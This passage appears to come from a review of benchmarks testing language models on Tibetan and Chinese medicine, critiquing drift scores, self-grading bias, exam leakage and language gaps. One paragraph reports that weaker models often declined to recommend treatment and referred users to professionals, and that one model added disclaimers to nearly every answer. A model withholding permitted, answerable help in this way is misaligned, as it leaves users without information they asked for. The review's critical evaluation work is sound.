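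On the open questions, most models wrote good Tibetan with poor content. GPT-5.4, which graded the answers, typically gave them between 0.83 and 0.89 out of 1 for language, but mostly between 0.20 and 0.50 for accuracy, usefulness, completeness and faithfulness to Tibetan medicine. Gemini had the best overall average zero-shot (0.47), and GPT-5.4 had the best one-shot (0.55). Someone relying on these answers couldn't tell from the fluent Tibetan that the medicine was wrong. Unlike most of the models, Claude also wrote weaker Tibetan, so its low scores may partly reflect trouble with the language.

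### GPT-5.4 as author, candidate and examiner

GPT-5.4 drafted TreeProbe's questions and their correct answers from the experts' forms, took the test, and graded every model's open answers, including its own.

Zhang and colleagues had people write the distractors so that GPT-5.4 would not write every option and then favour its own text. But if GPT-5.4 drafted only the correct option, that option is the only one of the four in its style, which could help it pick the right answer. The annotators did revise the drafts and remove questions whose answers stood out by length or register. GPT-5.4 came third zero-shot, so any advantage was too small to put it first.

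There is evidence that a model can score higher on a test it wrote. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write passages in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translate one another's passages into English, and grade the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first on its own test. This bias was larger when the model also graded the test. Xu and colleagues link the effect to the narrow, repetitive text that models produce in languages with little training data, and Tibetan is probably such a language. But GPT-5.4 worked from set passages of the *Four Tantras*, so it had less freedom to choose material that suited it.

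*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in medical grading. Eight models answered 620 questions from American doctors, and each ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias was strongest in the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol (2.94 places) and GPT-5.6 Terra (2.22). However, TreeProbe used scores rather than rankings. When the eight models scored answers on a five-point scale, Sol gave its own 0.32 points more than the other judges did, while Terra gave its own 0.75 points less. GPT-5.4's one-shot lead on the open questions is therefore doubtful, but the size and even the direction of any bias are unknown.

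To check GPT-5.4's grading, three Tibetan medicine experts scored 882 of the answers. On faithfulness to Tibetan medicine, the experts' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.42 with one another, and GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the experts' consensus. Zhang and colleagues consider these figures similar enough to use GPT-5.4 for overall trends. The comparison makes GPT-5.4 look better than it should, because a consensus of three people is less noisy than one person's scores. If the consensus was an average, the scores of a fourth, equally reliable expert would probably have a correlation of about 0.54 with it.

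### How the drift scores work

For the multiple-choice questions, Zhang and colleagues counted how often each model chose each kind of distractor. They call their main measure Ontology Drift Log-Odds (ODLO). It compares errors from the two outside systems with errors from within Tibetan medicine:

$$\text{ODLO} = \log\frac{N_{\text{Chinese}} + N_{\text{biomedical}} + 0.5}{N_{\text{Tibetan}} + 0.5}$$

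Each *N* is the number of times the model chose that kind of distractor. The 0.5 keeps the formula from breaking down when a count is zero. A second measure, Biomedical–TCM Drift Log-Odds (BTD-LO), compares the two outside systems with each other, where TCM is traditional Chinese medicine:

$$\text{BTD-LO} = \log\frac{N_{\text{biomedical}} + 0.5}{N_{\text{Chinese}} + 0.5}$$

A positive BTD-LO means that the model leans towards biomedicine, and a negative one that it leans towards Chinese medicine. Here are both scores, with natural logarithms, for three invented models that each answer 1,000 questions:

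| Invented model | Correct | Tibetan distractor | Chinese distractor | Biomedical distractor | ODLO | BTD-LO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Leans towards Chinese medicine | 600 | 120 | 180 | 100 | 0.84 | −0.59 |
| Confuses Tibetan concepts | 600 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

For the second model, ODLO is the logarithm of 280.5/120.5, which is 0.84, and BTD-LO is the logarithm of 100.5/180.5, which is −0.59.

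Zhang and colleagues treat any ODLO above zero as drift towards outside systems. But the model that guesses scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because there are two outside distractors for every Tibetan one. The third model scored zero even though it chose the Tibetan distractor twice as often as either of the others. A model could therefore choose the Tibetan distractor more often than chance would predict and still have a positive score.

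### Do the models drift more than a guesser would?

All six models scored above 0.48, and Claude had the highest score, 0.91. Whether these scores exceed chance depends on the base of the logarithm. The formulas are written with a plain "log" and no base. Log-odds normally use natural logarithms, and so does the standard "log" function in most programming languages, so that is the likely reading. Base 10 would give a very different result:

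| | Natural logarithm | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ODLO if errors are random | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Share of errors from outside systems at 0.48 | 62% | 75% |
| Share of errors from outside systems at 0.91 | 71% | 89% |

With natural logarithms, the reported range runs from below chance to somewhat above it. A model scoring near 0.48 would choose outside options less often than a random guesser. Claude's two scores imply that about 39% of its errors were biomedical, 33% Chinese and 29% Tibetan, whereas random errors would give a third each. Claude made roughly 1,940 errors zero-shot, so the difference is probably real, but it is small for what Zhang and colleagues call "systematic biomedical reframing". With base-10 logarithms, every model would be above chance and their claim would be much better supported.

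Guessing isn't a perfect baseline either. A model with some knowledge of Tibetan medicine might rule out insulin resistance but still confuse phlegm with wind, so even 62% of its errors coming from other medical systems would be surprisingly high. But the options from other systems are what competent doctors would say about the case, while an expert made the Tibetan distractor wrong on purpose. Some models may choose the outside options more often for that reason alone. Students of Tibetan medicine answering the same questions would be a better baseline.

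BTD-LO avoids this problem because each question has one Chinese and one biomedical distractor, so random errors give a score of zero whatever the base of the logarithm. GLM-4.7 scored −0.52 and Claude scored 0.17. If the logarithms are natural, GLM-4.7 chose the Chinese option about 1.7 times as often as the biomedical one, and Claude chose the biomedical option about 1.2 times as often as the Chinese one. The evidence that models lean towards different outside systems is therefore stronger than the evidence that they drift towards outside systems at all.

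### Questions the models had already answered correctly

In the two follow-up tests, Zhang and colleagues used only treatment questions that a model had answered correctly the first time. They kept a question only if experts from all three systems agreed that each system had a comparable treatment for the disease.

In the first follow-up, models chose among three treatments, each correct in its own medical system. Most models chose the Tibetan treatment 72 to 85% of the time. Claude chose it about 58% of the time, and DeepSeek only 50%. With one worked example, DeepSeek's share fell to 44%, while no other model's share fell.

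This is stronger evidence than the drift scores. Each model had already picked the Tibetan answer once, so ignorance is a less likely explanation when it then picks something else. Zhang and colleagues argue that the share should be close to 100% because the questions contain clear Tibetan cues. But a model that took the question as a general request for treatment could reasonably choose one of the others, which would be a treatment preference rather than drift.

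Some of the original correct answers must also have been lucky. Claude averaged 42% on the four kinds of question used in the follow-up. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest with a one-in-four chance each time, it would have known about 23% and guessed another 19% correctly, so nearly half of its correct answers would have been luck. In the follow-up, it would repeat all the answers it knew and a third of the lucky ones, or about 70% of its original correct answers. The same calculation gives 72% for DeepSeek and 82 to 90% for the other four models. Luck could therefore explain much of the shortfall from 100%, but probably not all of it, and more than 20 points remain unexplained for DeepSeek.

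Zhang and colleagues could improve on this rough estimate by asking each model the original question again, with the options in a different order, and counting how often it repeats its correct answer. Models often change their answers when only the order changes. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options on a set of general academic questions so that each option came first once. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer at least once on 20% of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B on 55%. On easier school science questions, the figures were 6% and 30%. These models are smaller than most in TreeProbe, and four orders give more chances to change than two. But if a model kept only 85% of its correct answers after a reshuffle, keeping 80% in the follow-up would hardly count as drift.

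The second follow-up replaced the outside treatment a model tended to prefer with one that was wrong even in the medical system it came from. Claude still chose the wrong biomedical treatment 10.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4 chose it 5.8% of the time. Gemini, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5 chose the wrong Chinese treatment less than 12% of the time. These rates are low for a question with three options, so the five models usually avoided an outside treatment when it was wrong in its own system.

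DeepSeek chose the wrong Chinese treatment 40.5% of the time and the correct Tibetan one 24.0%. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that some models follow their preferred system even when its answer is wrong. But a preference for Chinese medicine doesn't explain why DeepSeek chose the Chinese treatment more often when it was wrong than when it was correct, which was 26.7% of the time in the first follow-up. DeepSeek's answers were also fairly close to an even three-way split, so it may have been close to guessing.

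### Why Chinese medicine?

The developer's nationality doesn't fully explain the lean towards Chinese medicine. The Chinese models GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek lean that way, but Google's Gemini does too, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, also Chinese, hardly does. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lean comes from differences in training data and from a surface resemblance between Tibetan and Chinese medicine. Doctors in both systems examine the tongue and pulse and use many of the same plants, so a Chinese answer can look Tibetan in a way that biomedical terms don't.

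Tibetan and Chinese medicine share many medicines but often use them differently. *A comparative study on shared-use medicines in Tibetan and Chinese medicine* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined 136 medicines found in both systems. Only 14% had a similar purpose in both, while 49% had different purposes. Both use rhubarb root for constipation. Chinese medicine uses nutmeg for digestive complaints such as persistent diarrhoea, but Tibetan doctors also use it for rheumatic heart disease. A model that had learned about nutmeg from Chinese texts would recognise the ingredient in a Tibetan question but might get its use wrong.

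The pattern across kinds of question fits this explanation. Errors on treatment tended towards Chinese medicine, while errors on diagnosis and the causes of disease tended towards biomedicine or a mixture of the two. Even Claude's lean towards biomedicine disappeared in the first follow-up, which covered only treatment. It chose the Chinese option 21.0% of the time and the biomedical one 20.9%. But Zhang and colleagues proposed resemblance as the explanation after seeing the results and didn't test it directly. A direct test could check whether models choose the Chinese option more often when it shares an ingredient with the correct answer. The researchers do suggest asking the same questions in Tibetan, Chinese and English, which would show whether the language of a question affects the drift.

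TreeProbe can't detect drift towards Ayurveda, although Tibetan medicine takes much of its theory from it. *Unbalanced Flows in the Subtle Body* explains that the Tibetan names for the three humours are translations of Sanskrit terms from Ayurveda. The remedies overlap less. *A quantitative comparative analysis of the Four Medical Tantras of Tibetan medicine* (Garang, Zhaxi and colleagues, 2025) found 1,115 medicinal materials in the *Four Tantras* and 762 in an Ayurvedic classic, with 227 in both. A model that relied on Ayurveda could reach the correct Tibetan answer where the two systems agree. Where they differ, it might choose the Tibetan distractor, and TreeProbe would record a knowledge gap instead of drift.

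## Chinese medicine licensing questions: training data against model size

In January 2024, four Chinese-built models passed part of China's licensing exam for Chinese medicine practitioners, and four American-built models failed it. Zhu, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Language and cultural bias in AI*, gave the models 140 multiple-choice questions in Chinese on theory, diagnosis, herbs and formulas. Against a pass mark of 60%, the Chinese-built models averaged 78.4% and the American-built ones, which included ChatGPT-4 and Claude 2, averaged 35.9%. Every question began with the words "In traditional Chinese medicine theory", which left little reason for a biomedical answer, so the failures look more like gaps in knowledge of Chinese medicine than a drift toward biomedicine.

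Zhu and colleagues blamed the American models' mostly English training data. Their test couldn't show this, because the two groups of models differed in more than their data and nobody gave them biomedical questions for comparison. In later, much larger tests, the gap is still wide among small models, but by 2025 at least one large American model had nearly caught up.

### Small models and licensed practitioners

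In *TCMQA*, Huang, Lin and Lin (2026) tested 29 models on 38,279 questions from licensing exams and practice papers. The models have between 0.27 and 14.8 billion parameters, so many people could run them on their own computers. Each question has five options. About 6% have more than one correct option, and a model must pick all of the correct options and no others. Guessing would score about 19%.

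| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | All questions (%) | Questions that practitioners also answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | Ai2 | 13.7 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Google | 12.2 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Google | 8.0 | 44.7 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Alibaba | 1.5 | 60.8 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba | 7.6 | 75.0 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 9.7 | 75.0 | 81.4 |
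| Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba | 14.8 | 78.0 | 86.4 |
| Majority vote of three practitioners | | | | 64.9 |

The smallest Qwen in the table has an eighth as many parameters as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma but scored 21 points higher. Size still mattered within each family. Qwen3.5 rose from 36.8% at 0.9 billion parameters to 75.0% at 9.7 billion, though OLMo gained only about five points between 1 billion and 13 billion.

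Huang and colleagues conclude that pretraining data predicts skill in Chinese medicine far better than model size does. But they inferred the pretraining data from who built each model instead of measuring it, and their nine model families come from only three developers, one Chinese (Alibaba) and two American. Anything else that Alibaba does differently could produce the same pattern. Adding Llama and Mistral to the Western models, and GLM and DeepSeek to the Chinese ones, would have made the case much stronger.

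Takase and Honda estimate that the share of Chinese text in the training data is about seven times higher for Qwen 3 than for Gemma 3, which supports the idea that Chinese text explains the scores. But Qwen2.5 scored 3 to 9 points below the older Qwen2 at all three sizes they share. If Chinese text were the whole explanation, Alibaba would have had to train the newer models on less of it, or on worse text.

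Many of the questions existed only as PDFs, and Huang and colleagues converted them to a standard format using Qwen2.5-14B, the model that later got the top score. Where a scan was hard to read, the model may have filled in wording or an answer that it predicted. This could have raised Qwen's score a little, but hardly by 20 points.

### The 616 questions that all three practitioners missed

A hundred and one licensed practitioners each answered about 150 questions. For 4,801 of the questions, three practitioners answered independently, and the majority vote counts as correct if at least two were right. Nine models, all Qwen, beat the majority vote.

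The practitioners scored low for licence holders. Individually they got 62.1% right, barely above the usual pass mark, though they had nothing at stake and spent a median of 23.5 seconds on a question. They did worst on regulation (50.9%) and best on diagnosis and syndrome differentiation (73.0%). Huang and colleagues don't say where the practitioners are licensed. The study's on-screen labels use traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong but not in mainland China, and a practitioner from Taiwan could easily fail questions on mainland law.

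All three practitioners missed the same 616 questions. Qwen2-7B, the best model on the shared questions, got 87.3% of these right, slightly more than its 86.7% average. The other models' scores on them were also close to their averages. Huang and colleagues conclude that people and models find different questions hard. They argue that the practitioners' shared misses were not just chance, because three people answering independently at the same average accuracy would all miss only about 254 questions.

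The explanation may simply be that some groups were better at answering the questions than others. The researchers divided the questions into blocks of 150 and gave each block to one group of three people. Suppose that all questions are equally hard, but each member of one group gets 90% right and each member of another gets only 30%. All three members of the weaker group would miss the same question 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), while all three members of the stronger group would almost never do so. Across both blocks, about 17% of questions would have three wrong answers. Huang and colleagues' calculation would give only 6%, because it uses the average accuracy of 60% for everyone.

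The questions practitioners missed in common would then be ordinary ones that happened to go to a weak group, and a model would score the same on them as on any others, which is what the researchers observed. The groups would have to differ a lot to explain the whole result, but practitioners filled the blocks in order, so colleagues who enrolled together may have ended up in the same group. Huang and colleagues released the individual answers, so anyone can check by comparing questions within a block. Until someone does, the 87.3% is weak evidence that the model knows things practitioners generally don't.

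### More Chinese, more Chinese medicine, or the exam itself?

Qwen might lead because it learned from more Chinese text of every kind, because it learned from more text about Chinese medicine, or because its training data included the exam questions with their answers. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results on other tests:

| Reason for Qwen's lead | Biomedical questions in Chinese | Chinese medicine questions in English | New, unpublished Chinese medicine questions |
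|---|---|---|---|
| More Chinese text | Lead is about as large | Lead shrinks | Lead remains |
| More Chinese medicine text | Little or no lead | Much of the lead remains | Lead remains |
| Exam questions seen in training | Lead only if those questions leaked too | Lead probably shrinks | Lead shrinks |

Huang and colleagues ran none of these tests, so the evidence has to come from other models and other questions.

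In *Performance benchmarking of LLMs on Chinese national medical licensing education*, Tang, Chen and Wang (2026) gave six models 198 questions from China's national medical licensing exam, in both Chinese and English. Doubao-1.5-pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored highest at 92.0%, and ChatGPT-4o scored lowest at 82.8%. The language of the questions made no significant difference overall.

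*MTCMB* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on Chinese medicine practitioner exams of 94.2% for the same Doubao model and 75.2% for GPT-4.1. Doubao's lead over an OpenAI model was therefore about 9 points in biomedicine and 19 in Chinese medicine, even though GPT-4.1 is the newer of the two OpenAI models. The practitioner exam also has a biomedical part, which should make its gap smaller. If general command of Chinese fully explained Doubao's lead, the two gaps should be about equal. The comparison is rough because the questions and OpenAI models differ, but it suggests that something specific to Chinese medicine accounts for a good part of the 19-point gap.

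Results for open models are harder to interpret. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 172 of them in *OpenMedEval*, almost entirely on Chinese physician exams in specialties such as surgery and neurology. Llama-3.1-405B scored 95.0% on American licensing questions but 52.0% on the Chinese exams. Weakness in Chinese may not explain the drop, since Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell almost as far, from 88.5% to 55.1%. The Chinese exams may be harder, or the scoring may be at fault, because Bi and colleagues stopped each answer at 2,048 tokens and marked it wrong if the model hadn't yet chosen an option.

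A better comparison would use the same biomedical questions in two languages. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) translated American licensing questions into Chinese and other languages and gave them to 56 models, including versions of Qwen and Gemma. On questions originally written in English, the models scored significantly lower in most other languages. Giving the Chinese translations to the 29 models in TCMQA would show how much of Qwen's lead comes from reading Chinese better.

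Some evidence suggests that Chinese-built models know the literature of Chinese medicine especially well. In *TCM-3CEval* (2025), DeepSeek led the other models by a large margin on the classical texts and a smaller one on clinical decisions. Better reading of modern Chinese alone would be less likely to produce this pattern.

Exam questions have probably leaked into training data too. For *TCM-Eval*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected ten years of practitioner exam questions and had practitioners write new ones in the same style. Existing models did notably worse on the new questions. The new questions might just be harder, but a model the team had trained on Chinese medicine did equally well on both sets. That model averaged 96%, though, so a difference in difficulty would have been hard to detect from its scores.

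Leaked questions might also explain a pattern in TCMQA's results. Every Qwen model with at least 1.5 billion parameters scored 5 to 12 points higher on the questions that practitioners answered than on the full set, while the scores of Gemma and OLMo changed by less than four points. Another possible explanation is that practitioners could flag faulty questions for removal, and a cleaner set should help strong models most. But the smaller set may contain a larger share of old exam questions that are widely available online. TCMQA mixes papers from a web archive with an in-house practice collection, and Huang and colleagues don't report scores for each source. A larger Qwen lead on the web archive questions than on the practice collection would suggest leakage.

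To separate the effect of training data from that of model size, researchers would have to vary the data while keeping the model the same. OLMo would be a good starting point because Ai2 publishes its training data. Researchers could train one copy further on ordinary Chinese text, another on the same amount of Chinese medicine text without exam questions, and a third on practice questions. Testing all three on unpublished questions would show what each kind of text adds.

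### Recalling facts and naming the syndrome

Kong and colleagues tested larger models than those in TCMQA. They gave the models eight practitioner exams of 600 questions each. They also gave them 100 patient descriptions and asked them to name every syndrome and disease that applied to each.

| Model | Practitioner exam (%) | Syndromes and diseases, zero-shot (%) | Syndromes and diseases, few-shot (%) |
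|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 94.2 | 33.8 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.5 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.2 | 39.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen-Max | 90.5 | 30.0 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 86.6 | 32.3 | 35.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 82.3 | 20.3 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2 | 35.0 | 34.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6 | 12.8 | 38.5 |

Kong and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 scored 64.7% on the specialist exams and 75.2% on the practitioner exams, although their discussion lists it among the models that often passed 85% on recall. Google's Gemini passed 85% on the practitioner exams, so an American-built model could do well on them by 2025.

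The Chinese-built models' advantage almost disappears on syndrome differentiation. GPT-4.1 scored 15 points below Qwen-Max on the exam but slightly above it on the patient descriptions, though with 100 cases that slight lead could easily be chance. HuatuoGPT-o1, a large model tuned for medicine, did worse than every general model except Claude when given no examples.

Poor diagnosis doesn't fully explain the low scores. Claude went from 12.8% to 38.5% after seeing a few examples, which can't have taught it much Chinese medicine but probably showed it which labels to use and how many to give. Kong and colleagues describe the scoring as an exact match of labels, but 12.8% is impossible with 100 all-or-nothing cases, so they must have given some partial credit that they don't explain.

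They also don't report how practitioners would do on the same cases. *LingLanMedBench* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that different physicians can legitimately diagnose different syndromes in the same patient. If two good physicians agreed on only half the cases, a model that matched the answer key 40% of the time would be doing well.

Scores also depend heavily on the form of the question. Hua and colleagues tested models on the prescriptions in 2,000 case records by well-known physicians. They report an accuracy of 90.6% when a model chose the physician's prescription from five options, but an F1 score of 32.7 out of 100 when it had to write a list of herbs. F1 combines the share of the model's herbs that the physician used with the share of the physician's herbs that the model named. If both lists have ten herbs and three match, F1 is 30.

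These cases had not appeared online before the test, so leaked questions probably don't explain the 90.6% score. Recognising a suitable prescription is much easier than writing one. A low F1 doesn't prove that the herbs were wrong, because a different prescription can also be good. But a patient who asks a chatbot for a formula doesn't supply five options, so the high score is a poor guide to the formula she would get.

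### The same questions in English and Chinese

Zhao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines*, compared eight models' answers to 150 questions, each asked in both languages. They wrote the questions from ten guidelines for treating conditions such as gout and dry eye with Chinese medicine. Forty questions asked for a treatment based on the patient's syndrome, 80 asked about specific prescriptions, and 30 asked about theory. Experts in Chinese medicine scored the answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

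| Model | Developer | Mean score in English | Mean score in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | DeepSeek | 4.27 | 4.50 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | DeepSeek | 4.18 | 4.41 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.67 | 4.07 |
| ChatGLM-4 | Zhipu AI | 2.87 | 4.02 |
| Claude-4 | Anthropic | 3.02 | 4.01 |
| Claude-3.5 | Anthropic | 2.62 | 3.57 |
| Claude-4, thinking | Anthropic | 2.67 | 3.39 |
| Moonshot-v1 | Moonshot AI | 2.42 | 3.21 |

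All eight models did significantly better in Chinese than in English. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large-Scale and Lightweight Large Language Models for Traditional Chinese Medicine*, found the same for nine of eleven models on textbook questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the concepts lose meaning in translation. A simpler reason may be that Chinese medical journals published the guidelines, so a question in Chinese can use the same words as the text the model learned from. In English, the model has to match words like "dampness" or "stagnation" to the Chinese terms they translate.

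Claude-4 scored a full point higher in Chinese than in English, so part of the apparent knowledge gap in English is a failure to use knowledge the model already has. Someone who asks in English can therefore get a worse answer than the same model could give in Chinese.

The developer's country predicts these scores poorly. The two DeepSeek models scored highest in both languages, but the model from Moonshot, another Chinese company, scored lowest in both. ChatGLM-4 did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude-4 in Chinese, but clearly worse than GPT-4o in English.

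The accuracy scores here also depend on whether a model answers the question at all. The weaker models often told the user to see a professional instead of recommending a treatment, and the experts marked them down for it. Moonshot put a disclaimer in nearly every answer. Sending a patient with a suspected heart attack to a doctor would be good advice, even if it doesn't match the guideline's herbal formula. The average scores don't separate points lost through lack of knowledge from points lost through caution.

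### Are licensing exams a good measure?

*Clinically grounded evaluation of large language models for traditional Chinese medicine* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers rely on licensing exams largely because they are convenient. The questions come with answer keys and official authority, and each new study copies the last. The article offers no new data, but other studies provide evidence relevant to its main objections.

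One objection is that an exam question lists all the relevant signs. It doesn't test a practitioner's ability to decide what to ask, look at the tongue, feel the pulse, and change the prescription if the patient doesn't improve. Kong and colleagues' results fit this objection, since models with very different exam scores did about equally well at naming syndromes. However, the cases used to test syndrome naming also gave the model a finished description. Tests on fuller patient cases, covered in the next section, show other kinds of error.

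Zhou and colleagues also object that questions with one right answer don't suit Chinese medicine well, because a good practitioner adapts the treatment to the person. That objection is fair for prescriptions but much less so for basic knowledge. Whether a herb is dangerous in pregnancy shouldn't depend on the examiner's style, and a model that gets such questions wrong has a problem even if the exam format is flawed.

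Their most serious worry is that models may have already seen the test questions, since old exam questions are public and developers rarely disclose their training data. Researchers may then conclude that the models are strong and reuse the same questions. Models scored lower on new questions in Cheng and colleagues' test, which supports this concern. Prior exposure matters most for claims that a model has reached a practitioner's level. It affects comparisons between two models less, unless one saw more of the questions than the other, which could be the case with Qwen and Gemma.

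Published tests also lag well behind the models people use. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, published in September 2026, tested GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, all from 2025, on real cases. The newest models Hua and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, also date from 2025. TCMQA includes the more recent Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, but only in versions with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so its 21-point gap between a small Qwen and a larger Gemma may not hold for today's largest models.

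## Chinese medicine patient cases: when answers mix in Western concepts

A model that writes its own answer about a patient, instead of choosing from listed options, can mix two medical systems in one sentence. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Assessment of ChatGPT-4.0 and ChatGLM Series in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, counted how often this happened when four AI systems answered as Chinese medicine practitioners. ChatGPT-4.0 presented biomedical aims such as "preventing liver fibrosis" as Chinese treatment principles in 32 of 87 cases, while the three Chinese-built systems did so once in total.

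The gap is too large to be due to chance. Whether the phrases were mistakes is less clear, because ChatGPT matched the experts' treatment principles almost exactly as often as ChatGLM4, which showed no confusion, and doctors in China often combine Chinese and Western medicine.

### Four systems and 87 patients

Wang and colleagues collected published reports of successful treatment of fatty liver disease with Chinese medicine. In this disease, fat builds up in the liver, often in people with obesity or diabetes, and can lead to scarring (fibrosis) and eventually cirrhosis. They gave each system the patient's history and examination findings, including tongue and pulse, and asked for the syndrome, the treatment principles and the reasons for both. They started a new conversation for each case.

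The first two systems, ChatGPT-4.0 and ChatGLM4 (from the Chinese company Zhipu AI), could search the web. The third was ChatGLM4 with an uploaded document, a 2023 expert consensus on treating this disease with Chinese medicine. The fourth was ChatGLM3-6B, a small, older model that ran offline with the same consensus and the ideas of experts who had helped draft it. Wang and colleagues call this use of documents "knowledge base pretraining", but it is a form of retrieval, and they didn't train any of the models.

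Three senior practitioners scored every answer, and the researchers averaged their scores. To score syndromes, the researchers split each expert diagnosis into its elements. A patient with stagnant liver qi and a deficient spleen has two, so a system earned one point for naming either and two for naming both. The 87 patients had 272 elements in total. The researchers split treatment principles, such as "soothe the liver and strengthen the spleen", in the same way and got 338 elements. The practitioners also judged whether each explanation was reasonable.

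| System | Syndrome elements matched (%) | Treatment principles matched (%) | Syndrome explained reasonably (%) | Principles explained reasonably (%) | Cases with confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.0 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 46.7 | 41.8 | 32 |
| ChatGLM4 | 52.3 | 54.2 | 66.3 | 47.1 | 0 |
| ChatGLM4 with consensus | 56.1 | 62.1 | 79.7 | 52.9 | 0 |
| ChatGLM3-6B with consensus | 56.5 | 53.4 | 51.3 | 44.1 | 1 |

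This scoring doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so a system that listed every common fatty liver syndrome for every patient could match nearly all the elements without diagnosing any of them. This is a realistic worry, because *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* found that models' diagnoses often read like separate judgements on each symptom rather than one syndrome that accounts for them all.

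### Did the biomedical phrases replace anything?

Wang and colleagues recorded confusion when a biomedical description or aim replaced Chinese medicine's own analysis. Their examples include "regulating liver function", "improving fatty liver" and "enhancing digestive absorption function". If such a phrase replaces the Chinese medicine principle, the answer has drifted toward Western medicine.

Mixing in Western concepts is a practical problem because a Chinese treatment principle guides the choice of herbs. "Strengthen the spleen" leads to a different formula from "clear damp-heat". "Preventing liver fibrosis" fits every patient with this disease, whatever the syndrome, so it doesn't help a practitioner choose between the two formulas. "Enhancing digestive absorption function" looks like a modern paraphrase of "strengthen the spleen", but it also loses the information needed to choose a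 formula.

But if these biomedical phrases had often replaced the correct Chinese principles, ChatGPT should have matched far fewer of those principles than ChatGLM4 did. ChatGPT scored 182.33 out of 338 points, and ChatGLM4 scored 183.33. Most likely, ChatGPT usually gave the Chinese principles and added the biomedical aim to them. It may instead have lost points in the 32 confused answers and made them up in the other 55. Comparing its scores on the two groups would show which explanation is right.

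ChatGPT fell much further behind in its reasoning. The practitioners accepted its explanation of the syndrome in 47% of cases, compared with 66% for ChatGLM4. That difference might reflect a lack of knowledge and arguably matters more than the stray phrases.

Wang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT mixes in Western concepts because it learned mostly from English text. The licensing exam results in the previous section fit that explanation, but this study can't test it because ChatGPT and ChatGLM4 differ in many other ways, including which web pages they find when they search. Since the cases were already published, either system could also have found the original report containing the experts' diagnosis. Only about half the elements matched, so this can't have happened often.

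### What the consensus document improved

ChatGLM4 showed no confusion even without the consensus document, so the document can't have reduced it. With the document, ChatGLM4 improved mainly on treatment, matching about 27 more of the 338 treatment principles but only about 10 more of the 272 syndrome elements. It also explained the syndrome reasonably in 12 more cases.

The biggest changes were in specific recommendations. The number of answers with a suitable ready-made Chinese medicine rose from 0 to 27, with suitable acupuncture or massage points from 7 to 24, and with suitable herbs from 44 to 60. A consensus that lists treatments by syndrome would probably help in this way, because the model can look up the treatments once it has chosen a syndrome.

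Some scores fell when ChatGLM4 was given the document. It recommended seeking treatment under a practitioner's guidance in 47 cases, down from 67 without the document, and gave advice on managing emotions in 32, down from 45. Perhaps the model kept closer to the document and left out advice it would otherwise have added. The smaller changes could be noise, because each system answered each case once, at a setting that lets answers vary from run to run, and Wang and colleagues report no significance tests.

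The study's main conclusion is that web access plays a "critical role", because ChatGLM3-6B, the only offline system, came last in the overall assessment of answer quality. But ChatGLM3-6B was also the smallest and oldest model, and it matched slightly more syndrome elements than any of the others. Running ChatGLM4 with its search switched off would have tested this properly. The paper also reports the overall ranking inconsistently. ChatGPT is second in the abstract, ahead of ChatGLM4, but third in the results section, with 409 points to ChatGLM4's 429.

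### When mixing the systems earns points

In the same study, answers earned points for combining Chinese and Western medicine. An answer earned one point for using scans or liver function tests to assess the patient, and another for using such results to work out the syndrome, for example by inferring damp-heat from high blood lipids.

Suppose a system had written, "Her raised lipids point to damp-heat. Clear the damp-heat and prevent fibrosis." The first sentence would earn a point for integration, and the second would probably count as confusion. The distinction is defensible, because a test result can be evidence for a syndrome but a biomedical aim can't serve as a Chinese treatment principle. ChatGLM4 used test results to work out the syndrome in about 43 cases, more than any other system, and was never marked as confused. ChatGPT used them this way in about 30.

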